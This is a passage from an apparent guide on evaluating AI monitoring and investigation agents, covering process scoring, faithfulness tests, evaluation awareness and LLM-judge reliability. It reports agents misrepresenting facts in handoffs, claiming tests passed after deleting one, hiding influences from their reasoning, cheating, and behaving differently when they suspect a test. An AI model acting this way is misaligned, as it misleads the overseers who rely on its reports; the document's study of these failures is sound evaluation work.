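Scoring both the verdict and the investigation gives four combinations, each of which calls for a different response:

| | Sound investigation | Unsound investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | Count it as a success. | Don't count it as evidence of skill. Look for a giveaway in the case, remove it and run the case again. |
| Wrong verdict | Recheck the label, then the rules for turning findings into a verdict. | Find the earliest check that failed and fix that first. |

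Agents reach the right verdict through unsound investigations often enough to matter. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,136 runs in which coding agents produced working fixes, and classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", meaning a weak process happened to succeed. In the web-agent study, agents averaged 64% for decisions but only 1.5% for reasoning on one group of Reddit cases.

Such gaps don't directly measure the share of lucky verdicts. The agents chose from a short list of actions, so guessing would often work, and the scoring gave partial credit for cautious choices. An agent that escalated a fraudulent order earned 0.8 when the right answer was to refuse it. To find the true share, an evaluator has to count the runs in which the agent reached the right verdict without enough evidence. If 10 of Agent A's 40 catches lacked evidence, its recall would still be 40/50, or 0.80, but counting only well-supported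 catches would lower it to 30/50, or 0.60.

When an agent investigates well but reaches the wrong verdict, the problem may lie outside the investigation. On Reddit cases that required checking a claim against its source, agents visited 75% of the required pages, more than on any other group of Reddit cases, but had the lowest decision score, 40%. Many found the contradiction and then chose the wrong action, so clearer rules about which action fits which finding might help more than extra searching.

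A low score sometimes reflects a flaw in the scoring. In one of Akshathala and colleagues' scenarios, the agent had to cut costs by shutting down little-used servers, and company policy required approval. The agent stopped to ask for permission in every run and scored 0% for completion. A sound investigation can also reach the wrong conclusion because the available evidence was misleading, so one such case is a weak reason to change the agent.

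### Disqualifying "corrupt success"

A stricter approach is to let a serious fault in the process cancel the success. Cao and colleagues do this in Procedure-Aware Evaluation, which scores an agent on four axes:

- **Utility**: whether the agent completed the task.
- **Efficiency**: how much time, text and tool use it needed.
- **Interaction quality**: how well it served the user, for example by answering questions and respecting stated wishes.
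- **Procedural integrity**: whether it followed the rules and told the truth about them, about the data and about its own actions.

A run counts as a success only if it also passes six yes-or-no checks. Four cover integrity: the agent's actions obeyed the policy, its statements about the policy were accurate, it did what it claimed to have done, and the facts it gave matched the tool results. The other two ask whether it respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

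gated success = task success × check 1 × check 2 × … × check 6

One failed check makes the whole product zero. Cao and colleagues call a completed task that fails a check a "corrupt success". They tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with four attempts at each task:

| Model and setting | Success rate | After the six checks | Successes disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
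| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The checks also changed the ranking. In retail, Mistral was ahead of Kimi on ordinary success but well behind it when the checks were included. Consistency fell even more sharply. The share of retail tasks at which GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts fell from 58% to 24%.

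In one of the disqualified runs, a customer complained about a delayed flight and falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a "regular" member. It then passed her to a human colleague with a summary that described her as a Gold member and asked for an exception. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. A monitoring agent could also write a report that contradicts a record it had looked up, and a reader who trusted the report would have no reason to check the record.

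The size of these drops depends partly on the method. If an agent passes each check 95% of the time, and failures are independent, it passes all six about 74% of the time. The method also treats a misquoted fare the same as an unauthorised cancellation. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk. An evaluation of a monitoring agent could reasonably disqualify runs that break a binding rule or mislead the reader about something important, and record lesser faults separately.

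GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline runs it had flagged as corrupt successes and agreed with about 94–95% of the flags. Reversing the mistaken flags would raise GPT-5's airline score only from 44% to 45%. But the review covered only flagged runs, so it can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

### The case for process evaluation

Gritta and colleagues argue that any evaluation of agents for critical work should assess the agent's process as well as its answer, for three reasons. Without a record of the process, nobody can trace a failure to the part that caused it. People may wrongly trust a plausible answer whose justification is invented. And an agent that gathers information carelessly can pass errors on to everyone who uses its work. The researchers also argue that good research habits change less than answers do, so process checks can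 remain useful when the right answer changes or is unknown.

Their method is a checklist of yes-or-no questions written for each task, with more weight on riskier steps. In one task, the agent had to identify a Formula 1 race from a driver's remark and add up the points that drivers over 28 scored in the following race. The checklist had 12 questions:

| Model | Weighted process score | Right answer? |
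|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | No |
| o3-mini | 25 | No |

GPT-4.1 lost 16 points only because it added the numbers itself instead of using code. GPT-4.1-mini's only error was failing to identify the right drivers, for which it lost three points. Gritta and colleagues deliberately penalised tool violations more than reasoning errors, and they leave the choice of weights to experts in each field. These weights would be hard to defend for a monitoring agent, because misreading the evidence does more harm than adding five numbers without code.

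The example does support the advice to look closely at runs where the two scores diverge. A right answer with a low process score may mean that the agent took a shortcut, that the checklist has an error, or that the agent found a good approach nobody had thought of.

### Many valid paths

The main objection to scoring the process is that it can penalize sound investigations. An analyst can start with login records or with network traffic and reach the same well-supported conclusion, but if the evaluator compares each run with one reference path, a run that took a different route loses points. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticizes existing methods for this, saying they rely mostly on a single reference path. *AgentLens* likewise found sound runs that would have looked weak if scored only on their overlap with a reference. Akshathala and colleagues acknowledge that their specifications may not cover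 every valid solution.

Scoring only outcomes doesn't avoid the problem, because an expected outcome can also assume one path. In a τ-bench case that Cao and colleagues describe, a customer wanted to cancel or change a flight because of a family emergency, and the rules allowed neither. The agent refused both requests and offered a new booking for $186, which the rules did allow. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could book, and the agent got full marks. If it had made the booking, it would have scored zero, because the benchmark treated any change to the database as a failure.

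A better answer is to use checks that don't depend on the agent's route or its verdict. For example:

- Every fact in the report appears in something the agent retrieved.
- Every action the agent claims to have taken appears in the log.
- The agent used only information that was available at the time and that it had permission to see.
- A claim that something did not happen rests on a search that ran and covered the right place and period.

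*GroundEval* (2026) uses fixed rules, with no LLM judge, to score several properties of an investigation, including whether the agent stayed within its access permissions and time limits and whether it verified that something was absent. An agent that starts with login records and one that starts with network traffic can both pass all of these checks.

An agent can pass checks for false statements by running one narrow search, reporting the result accurately and closing the case. These checks also don't catch bad inferences from true facts. To judge whether an agent gathered enough evidence, an evaluator needs to know what mattered in the case.

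It helps to list the facts an agent has to establish instead of the steps it has to take. "Find out who was using the account at 10:45" can be met by any query that answers the question, while "open the login table" can be met by only one. Gritta and colleagues partly follow this approach, in that many of their questions allow any of several tools, and an agent that fails an early step can still earn points later. But their question about using code for the sum requires a particular method. The web-agent study's list of required pages has a similar weakness, since an agent that finds the same fact on another page may get no credit.

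The web-agent researchers tested whether their results depended on the choice of pages by removing one required page at a time and recalculating the scores. The average scores ranked the models in the same order as before, but this was guaranteed, because averaging a score over every way of leaving out one page always gives back the original score. A more informative test would be to have experts solve some of the cases independently, then score their work against the list of required pages to see whether they get full marks.

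Some steps should remain compulsory on every path, such as checking what depends on a system before changing it. Any other step should come off the required list if a competent analyst could skip it and still reach a well-supported conclusion. When a review finds a valid route that the list missed, the evaluator should add it and rescore every agent in the comparison, because correcting only the run under review would favour the agents whose runs were reviewed most closely.

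## Testing whether the written reasoning explains the decision

An agent's report can be accurate and well argued without giving the real reason for the verdict. Suppose an agent escalates an alert about an employee's account and cites a log entry that shows a login from a country where the company has no staff. The entry is real and is a good reason to escalate. But when an evaluator deletes the entry and reruns the case, the agent still escalates, perhaps because it escalates any alert with "high severity" in the title.

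The reasoning in this report is *sound* because the evidence exists and supports the conclusion. It may not be *faithful*, meaning it may not reflect what determined the verdict. An agent that wrote "escalated because the title says high severity" might be giving its real reason and still be reasoning badly.

An analyst who only has to settle this one alert needs only a sound report, because they can check the login themselves. Faithfulness matters for predicting what the agent will do next time. If the alert's title decides the verdict, the agent may dismiss the same foreign login under a milder title, and the analyst could not tell this from its earlier reports.

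### Removing or changing the cited evidence

The most direct test is to take the evidence away:

1. Choose a run, and note the verdict and the evidence cited for it.
2. Replay the run from its log up to the step where that evidence arrived.
3. Delete or alter that one item and let the agent continue.
4. Do this several times, and also run replays that change nothing and replays that only reword the item.
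5. Compare how often each version ends in the original verdict.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with search agents. It deletes one of ten search results, replays the run from that point, and repeats this for every result at every search. The paper attributes any later difference to the deleted document, which is safe only if the agent would have behaved the same way in a replay with nothing deleted. The unchanged replays in step 4 show how consistently it does.

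If deleting the login entry often changes the verdict, the entry influenced it, though not necessarily for the stated reason. An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret because other evidence, such as thousands of files downloaded that night, may have been enough. The evaluator can delete the login and the downloads separately, then together. If the agent still escalates without any of the cited evidence, and finds nothing new during the replay, the cited evidence probably didn't decide the case.

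*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) includes the rewording control. Its agent responded correctly to 92% of paraphrases but only 69% of edits that changed what the evidence supported. In one example, the question was where a museum's founder was born. After the researchers removed the passage naming the town, a rival system still gave the town's name and cited a passage that identified only the founder.

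The problem of other evidence largely disappears when the designer of the case knows which record is decisive. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built such cases for agents that take actions like issuing refunds. In 43 of them, they withheld one record that the agent needed before it could properly act. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash acted 37–45 percentage points less often without the record than with it, but they still acted in 20 to 23 of the 43 cases.

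In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, the agent had called the tool that should have supplied the record. An agent could therefore truthfully report that it had run the check even though the check had not produced the evidence.

The researchers also added a statement from the requester that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The agents then acted much less often, in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. Small changes in wording can evidently matter more than the evidence, so an evaluator who removes a record should leave the rest of the case unchanged.

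### Inserting a hint

A second test adds something that ought not to affect the verdict, such as a note that a senior analyst thinks the alert is harmless. The evaluator runs each case with and without the note, keeps the cases where the verdict changed to match it, and checks whether the written reasoning mentions the note as a reason:

faithfulness rate = changed verdicts where the text credits the hint / all changed verdicts

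Some verdicts would have changed without the note. Suppose an agent escalates 100 cases, then dismisses 30 of them when the note is added. The agent credits the note in its written reasoning for 18 of the 30, or 60%. If six of the 100 verdicts would also have changed on a rerun without the note, the note probably caused about 24 of the changes, and the true rate could be as high as 18/24, or 75%.

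In early experiments of this kind, biased prompts could change a model's answer even though its reasoning never mentioned the bias. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested several kinds of misleading cue and found that models trained to reason at length before answering mentioned the cue more often than seven ordinary models, which rarely did.

More recent results show how much the rate depends on the grader. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models from several families. A Claude Sonnet judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, while a combination of text matching and a smaller model rated 82.6% faithful. The two methods differed by 43 points on hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, and by 33 points on what the paper calls "consistency" hints. A faithfulness rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints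 and grading method were used. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds that the rate varies with where and how the cue reaches the model.

*Lie to Me* also found signs that models noted the hint in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. The comparison relied on keywords, so the size of the gap between reasoning and answer is uncertain. This finding is still a good reason to test a monitoring agent's reasoning and report separately, because most readers see only the report.

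Hint tests cover only the influences that testers thought to insert. An agent that always discloses the influence of a senior analyst's note may still omit the influence of an alert's title.

### Repeating the run

The simplest test is to run the agent on the same case several times and compare the reasons it gives. If it escalates every time but gives a different main reason each time, no single report can fully explain why it escalates. The different reasons may all be good ones, though, and an agent whose reasons stay the same can be repeating a wrong explanation.

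*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, August 2026) shows that a financial agent's stable verdict proves little about the reasoning behind it. The study used 32 invented cases covering credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio management, and 32 real credit applications. In one test, Han ran each invented case ten times with the model's usual random sampling. The recorded text differed at every stage in all 32 cases, but in seven of them the verdict was the same in all ten runs.

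Different wording can express the same reasoning, so Han also ran a looser comparison of only the numbers and recommended actions in the text. When a single model call made the decision, these matched across all repetitions in 8 of 32 cases each for a small open model and Claude Sonnet 5. With five or more agents passing work along a chain, they never matched across all repetitions. A long chain has more text to match, so this doesn't show that its reasoning is less stable. The comparison also doesn't distinguish 12 late payments from 12 months.

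With its random sampling turned off, a small model gave the same verdict and exactly the same text in every repetition of the 32 real applications. It also approved every applicant, including 12 whom an ordinary credit model had denied. A repeat test therefore needs cases that call for different verdicts, and the evaluator should report how many cases received each verdict.

The study directly tested faithfulness only once, using the ordinary credit model, which is a simple formula. The model had denied an applicant with a risk score of 0.5580, just above the 0.55 cutoff. Han changed three of the applicant's details, one at a time. Each change brought the score below the cutoff and turned the denial into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons.

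After a routine update, the model scored the same applicant at 0.5488 and referred the case without any such change. An explanation from the updated model could not account for the original denial. The update changed 23 of 1,937 decisions, while the AUROC stayed at 0.790. Anyone who may have to explain an old verdict should keep the exact version that produced it, which is often impossible when another company hosts the model. Han compared four releases of Claude Opus spanning about six months and found that the usual verdict on the invented cases stayed the same at first, then changed in about three of 32.

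Han did not measure whether the LLM agents' explanations were faithful. The results show that repeatability is a poor substitute for that measurement.

Repeat runs can also reveal when an agent's reasoning has drifted but its verdicts have not changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose comparing new reasoning with an approved set of past runs. In their simulation, a common way of setting the alarm threshold flagged about 90% of unchanged high-risk agents. Basing the threshold on samples the same size as those used in live monitoring removed the problem. They have not shown that it works on real agents.

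### Comparing the text with the log

The last test compares the steps an agent describes with the tool calls in its log. It overlaps with the grounding checks in the previous section and can prove a statement false without reruns. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked for such mismatches and other misbehaviour in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of misrepresented success. In one, the agent marked a set of tests as "converted" after deleting one it had failed to convert.

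A match between the written reasoning and what the agent did proves less than a mismatch. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes answers that name a file the agent did open, when the right answer was a different file. Establishing whether a tool's result affected the verdict also requires one of the other tests.

It helps to check separately whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning and whether the action follows from the conclusion. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, did this with agents playing simulated poker, where every decision had a known reference action. The gap was mainly between reasoning and conclusion. In about a third of the interpretable errors, Claude Haiku estimated the inputs correctly, restated its rule, and then reached a conclusion that contradicted the rule. Of these errors, 99.5% were on the cautious side. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically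 cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. A monitoring agent with the same problem would state a threshold for escalation and then escalate cases below it. An evaluator can detect this by applying the agent's stated rule to its own numbers.

### When the agent suspects a test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and this can change what they do. Anthropic examined audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 for internal signs of this awareness. In 43% of the transcripts, it linked the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

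Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. The direction of that effect depended on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong.

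*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment that added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The line hints at the test's purpose, so the result is compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found.

A score from staged cases may therefore be too high or too low, even if the agent's text never mentions testing. Faithfulness tests are probably more prone to this problem than most tests, because a missing record or an oddly placed hint can make a case look artificial.

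Using real cases reduces the risk. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that starts from conversations in a recent deployment, with identifying details removed. OpenAI acknowledges that outside researchers rarely have such data, but a security team can replay its own past alerts and check whether the agent does about as well on them as on staged cases of similar difficulty.

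### How much weight written reasoning deserves

Given these problems, some evaluators score only what the agent did. Lin and colleagues use fixed rules to check tool calls, their order and their results, and ignore the written reasoning, so an agent can't earn points with a persuasive explanation. But they note that the log shows what information the agent had but not which parts it relied on. If two agents run the same queries and one misreads the results, the log alone may not show why their verdicts differ.

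*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that written reasoning is still worth monitoring as evidence, though it is imperfect and possibly fragile. It deserves the most weight when the model needs to write its reasoning out to get the answer. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which two small Qwen models had to decide whether to move a file that might be locked. With their own reasoning, they never moved a locked file. When the researchers inserted reasoning written for an otherwise identical case in which the file was unlocked, the models moved the locked file in 43 of 114 and 41 of 104 cases, about as often as they normally moved an unlocked one.

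In a harder version, the lock had changed once, so the models had to work out its current state. Without written reasoning, one model moved the locked file in 17 cases and the unlocked file in four. With reasoning, it moved the locked file in four cases and the unlocked file in 37. An evaluator can run the same comparison on a monitoring agent by turning its reasoning off, where that is possible. If the verdicts get no worse, the agent didn't need the text to reach them, so the text is weaker evidence of how it reached them.

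An agent can also state openly in its reasoning what it is doing and still mislead a reviewer. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave older models tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source. In 65% of its reasoning on one kind of source, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. This looks responsible to a reviewer who sees the reasoning but not the original instructions.

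The sensible compromise is to base pass-or-fail scores on logged actions and use the reasoning to look for faults. An admission in the reasoning is worth following up, as with the coding agent that claimed to have converted all its tests but had written in its reasoning that it had removed one. But an agent shouldn't be cleared just because its reasoning shows no faults, and good results for one model shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

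## Grading reports and checking the graders

Most people who rely on a monitoring agent never open its trace. They read the report and act on it, so an error there can do harm even if the investigation behind it was sound. Grading a report takes four steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims.
2. Check each claim against what the agent retrieved.
3. Compare the claims with a list of findings that a competent investigator should have reached.
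4. Rate how specific the report is and whether its reader could act on it.

An LLM judge often does much of this work, and then someone has to check the judge.

### Claims, evidence and expected findings

Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, give formulas for the third step. An LLM splits both the agent's answer and a reference answer into the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own. It then pairs them off, with no partial credit:

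- precision = matched claims / claims in the report
- recall = matched claims / expected claims
- accuracy = matched claims / (claims in the report + expected claims − matched claims)

In their worked example, an agent had to choose data and define a target for a model that flags credit card accounts at risk of default. Its answer contained about 14 claims and the reference about 12, and five matched. Precision was therefore 5/14 (36%), recall 5/12 (42%) and accuracy 5/21 (24%). The agent had picked the wrong datasets and used a value that didn't exist in the data. Yet the judge gave the answer 8.5 out of 9 for tone and 8.0 for clarity, which helped raise its overall score to 5.1. Scores for facts and presentation should stay separate, because otherwise high marks for presentation can offset factual errors.

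Tamhane and colleagues read low precision as a sign of hallucination, but a claim can be true and still be missing from the reference. Checking claims against the evidence as well separates the two problems:

| | On the expected list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by retrieved evidence | Correct finding | Useful extra or irrelevant detail, for an expert to decide |
| Not supported | Lucky guess, or copied from the alert | Unsupported claim |

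Suppose a report makes ten claims, and the evidence supports eight of them. Six of those eight are on a list of nine expected findings, and the two unsupported claims are not. Precision against the list is 60% and recall is 67%, but 80% of the claims are grounded.

Reference answers can go out of date when the data keeps changing, so Tamhane and colleagues write each one as a short program that can recalculate the answer from live data during the test. This method would suit a monitoring agent that reports, for example, the number of failed logins in the past day. A written list of answers is enough for a test that replays old cases.

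### LEGION: 74 attacks, four scores

Amouyal and colleagues grade security reports in a similar way in their benchmark, LEGION. A security expert wrote its 74 attack scenarios, of which four take minutes, 44 take hours and 26 take several days. Each scenario comes with a list of the attack's events, the findings an investigator should reach, and the *indicators of compromise*, which here are the network addresses, domains, links and email addresses involved in the attack. The simulated logs also contain innocent activity that looks suspicious, such as an employee logging in from abroad while travelling.

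The researchers tested five agent designs running on GPT-5.5:

- **Direct**: the agent investigates however it likes.
- **ReAct**: it writes out a thought before every round of tool calls.
- **See-Plan-Act**: it makes a plan, carries it out and can ask to replan.
- **Reflexion**: a critic reviews a draft report, and the agent investigates the gaps.
- **Multi-agent**: a coordinator assigns work to specialists and combines their findings.

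| Score | What it grades | Range across the five designs |
|---|---|---|
| Event recall: share of attack events that came up | Investigation | 0.89–0.97 |
| Findings recall: share of expected findings in the report | Report | 0.91–0.96 |
| Indicator recall: share of the attack's indicators in the report | Report | 0.82–0.88 |
| Indicator precision: share of listed indicators that belong to the attack | Report | 0.61–0.72 |

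The reports' main weakness is precision. Between 28% and 39% of their indicators were unrelated to the attack, so an analyst who blocked everything on the list would also block legitimate addresses. Tripling the amount of innocent activity that looked suspicious hardly changed precision for the ReAct design (0.67 against 0.69). LEGION has no precision score for findings, so an agent can add false conclusions to its report without losing points.

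Recall was much lower for attacks with no obvious anomaly. The reports contained 38–75% of the expected findings for invoice fraud spread over weeks, and 52–72% for employees who downloaded files in bulk before resigning.

Amouyal and colleagues also ran some designs on four other models, with one run per scenario. These are the report scores for the multi-agent design:

| Model | Findings recall | Indicator recall | Indicator precision |
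|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

Gemini's reports left out most of the conclusions but had the most accurate lists of indicators. More than half of the indicators listed in Claude's reports were wrong. Gemini's reports would be better for blocking addresses automatically, while Claude's would be more useful for briefing a manager.

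The baseline was a fixed workflow written by experts. It chose one of four playbooks based on the source of the alert and ran 13 to 19 steps in a set order, using earlier results to fill in later queries. A single LLM call then wrote the report. Because an LLM also writes the agents' reports, the comparison mainly tests whether letting the agent choose its own queries helps. Amouyal and colleagues report that the agents did significantly better on both kinds of recall and on F1 for indicators. They don't state the size of the gap in their discussion of the result, so a buyer can't tell whether it is worth the extra cost.

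### Answering questions from the report

A different approach is to test what someone can learn from the report. Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Feature Engineering for Agents* with agents that monitor deployed machine-learning models. The agents' reports explain how incoming data has drifted from the model's training data and what to do about it. For each of three synthetic datasets, GPT-4o wrote 39 multiple-choice questions based on a reference report, then tried to answer them from each agent's report, with "I don't know" as an option.

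The table compares the researchers' system, CAMA, with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the published figures for the other two categories.

| Model and method | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, CAMA | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, step by step | 59.0% | 35.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, CAMA | 90.6% | 0% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 74.3% | 19.7% | 6.0% |

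CAMA's reports clearly covered more, but there is no sign that their information was more accurate. When GPT-4o gave an answer, it was right about 91–92% of the time with either method. An evaluator who reports only the share of questions answered correctly would miss this distinction between coverage and accuracy.

The method takes few resources and needs no judgement about style. But it needs a baseline in which the LLM answers without any report, because the LLM may guess some answers from general knowledge. It also can't catch false statements that no question covers.

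### Writing an anchored rubric

The fourth step, rating specificity and usefulness, needs a rubric. In an **anchored rubric**, every point on the scale comes with a description of what a report at that level contains. Here is an example for a security report:

| Score | Specificity | Usefulness for action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Names no account, machine or time | Recommends nothing, or something that doesn't fit the findings |
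| 1 | Names the account or machine, but not what happened or when | Recommends a sensible action but omits details needed to carry it out |
| 2 | States who, what and when, and points to the log entries | Gives a first step that the reader could take at once |

LEGION's instructions to its judge contain a good rule for specificity. A finding counts only if the report gives concrete details, such as an address or a time. It doesn't count if the agent merely repeats the alert, speculates, or mentions it only in a recommendation.

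Vague descriptions make scores depend on who is grading. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, asked five experts whether an agent had stayed within its intended scope. Of the same 30 outputs, one expert marked one "below target" and another marked 13. The researchers attribute the disagreement to how the experts interpreted the rubric. Having two people independently grade a few reports would show which descriptions they read differently, so that those can be rewritten before the real grading starts.

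A rubric also needs to cover unusual reports. Following the rubric's instruction to ignore content, the judge in the same study rated an output that contained only a software error message as clearly structured. It also gave low completeness scores to correct refusals of harmful requests. A "not applicable" option would have avoided the second problem.

Even a good rubric can't replace a test of what readers achieve with a report, as the *Insights Generator* study showed.

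### Hiding whether the verdict was right

A grader who knows that a verdict was wrong is likely to find faults in the report. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured how strongly such information affects LLM judges that can run code and query databases. Each judge first assessed an agent's run three times without a hint, and the majority result counted as its verdict. The researchers then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion.

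The note was false whenever the judge had been right, yet it overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived, then marked the run as a failure anyway. In about 67–75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes, the judge likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted only skimming the run changed about one correct verdict in ten.

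Telling the judge that an error was present had a much larger effect than asking it to check for one, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". On four of the five datasets, notes that wrongly claimed failure did more damage than notes that wrongly claimed success. Simple countermeasures reduced the harm but didn't eliminate it, and they also stopped the judge from accepting helpful corrections.

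Scores from earlier graders can have a similar effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested an explicit warning and step-by-step reasoning as remedies on one combination of model and task, and neither reduced the influence of a previous score. A judge's explanation may not reveal this kind of bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers labelled as recent or as written by an expert, but hardly ever mentioned those labels in their explanations.

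The safest approach is to remove this information before grading:

- Delete the label, analysts' closing notes, earlier scores and the name of the agent.
- Grade grounding, specificity and usefulness first, without the expected findings, since these reveal the right answer.
- Compare the report with the expected findings in a separate call, or with a different grader.

The report still contains the agent's verdict, and a human expert may guess whether it was right. An evaluator can measure how much such a belief affects the scores by randomly labeling copies of the same reports "correct" or "incorrect" and comparing the scores they receive.

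### A judge that likes everything

*TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an LLM judge with experts who didn't know which system had written each report. The reports explained why an agent had failed at 50 tasks. Claude Code and the researchers' own system, also called TraceSIR, each wrote reports with two underlying models in three areas of work, 12 in all.

The grading protocol, ReportEval, gives each report five scores from 0 to 10, for overall structure, error analysis, root cause analysis, suggested improvements and overall usefulness. All five have equal weight in a total out of 100. Six experts took part, with at least two grading each area, and GPT-5 graded every report three times. These are the totals averaged over the three areas:

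| System and model | Experts | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| TraceSIR, Claude Opus 4.6 | 82 | 91 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 89 |
| TraceSIR, GLM-5 | 60 | 87 |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 51 | 74 |

GPT-5's scores produce the same ranking as the experts' scores, but they are much higher and differ much less among the top three. With a pass mark of 80, 11 of the 12 reports would pass on GPT-5's scores and two on the experts' scores. In one area, GPT-5 gave a slightly higher score to a report that the experts had scored 21 points below the competing one.

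A correlation doesn't measure such generosity. If a judge gave every report 20 points more than the experts did, its scores would still correlate perfectly with theirs. The judge in the web-agent study correlated with human graders at 0.92, but it could still have been too generous. Evaluators should also compare the judge's average score with the experts' average, and set a pass mark on the judge's scores only after checking where experts would set it.

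### Cohen's kappa

For yes-or-no grades, the obvious measure is how often the judge and the expert agree. But when nearly all claims are good, two graders will agree most of the time even if one of them isn't paying attention. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its own overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

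Suppose that experts consider 90 of 100 claims good. A judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Its chance agreement is also 90% (1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1), so its kappa is 0. A more careful judge passes 86 of the good claims and four of the ten bad ones:

- observed agreement: (86 + 6) / 100 = 0.92
- chance agreement: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82
- kappa: (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

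Raw agreement differs by only two points between a judge that is useless and one that catches most of the bad claims.

LEGION's judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the researchers on 98 of 100 judgements about findings. In the main test, the reports contained more than 90% of the expected findings. If the sample of 100 was similar, a judge that always answered "found" would have agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was probably much better than that, but fewer than ten examples would have tested whether it can recognise a missing finding.

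Chance-corrected measures also put the results of Tamhane and colleagues in perspective. Three experts and an LLM judge assessed 53 of the data-science agent's answers. The researchers report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a measure that, like kappa, is 0 for a judge no better than chance. The counts and kappas below follow from their published precision and recall:

| Reference answer given to the judge | Agreed with experts, of 53 | MCC | Kappa |
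|---|---|---|---|
| Program that produces the answer | 34 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Written instructions | 33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| None | 17 | −0.38 | −0.37 |

The paper reports a 29% improvement in MCC from replacing written instructions with programs, which amounts to only one more agreement out of 53. Having a reference answer made a much larger difference. Without one, the judge graded the agent against checks taken from the agent's own instructions and did worse than chance.

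Raw agreement and kappa should always be calculated on the same cases. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, and found that raw agreement was 34–41 points higher than kappa. Correcting for chance doesn't explain the whole gap, because the paper's raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while its kappa apparently includes them. The best judge had a raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. If chance agreement was one third, that kappa implies agreement of only about 67% with ties included.

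### Aligning a judge with experts

Granqvist and colleagues show how to choose and adjust a judge. They evaluated ChatInvent, an agent that helps chemists at AstraZeneca design molecules and plan how to make them. Five experts graded 30 of its outputs for completeness, relevance, clear structure and staying within scope. They graded five of these outputs twice and gave the same score 82% of the time.

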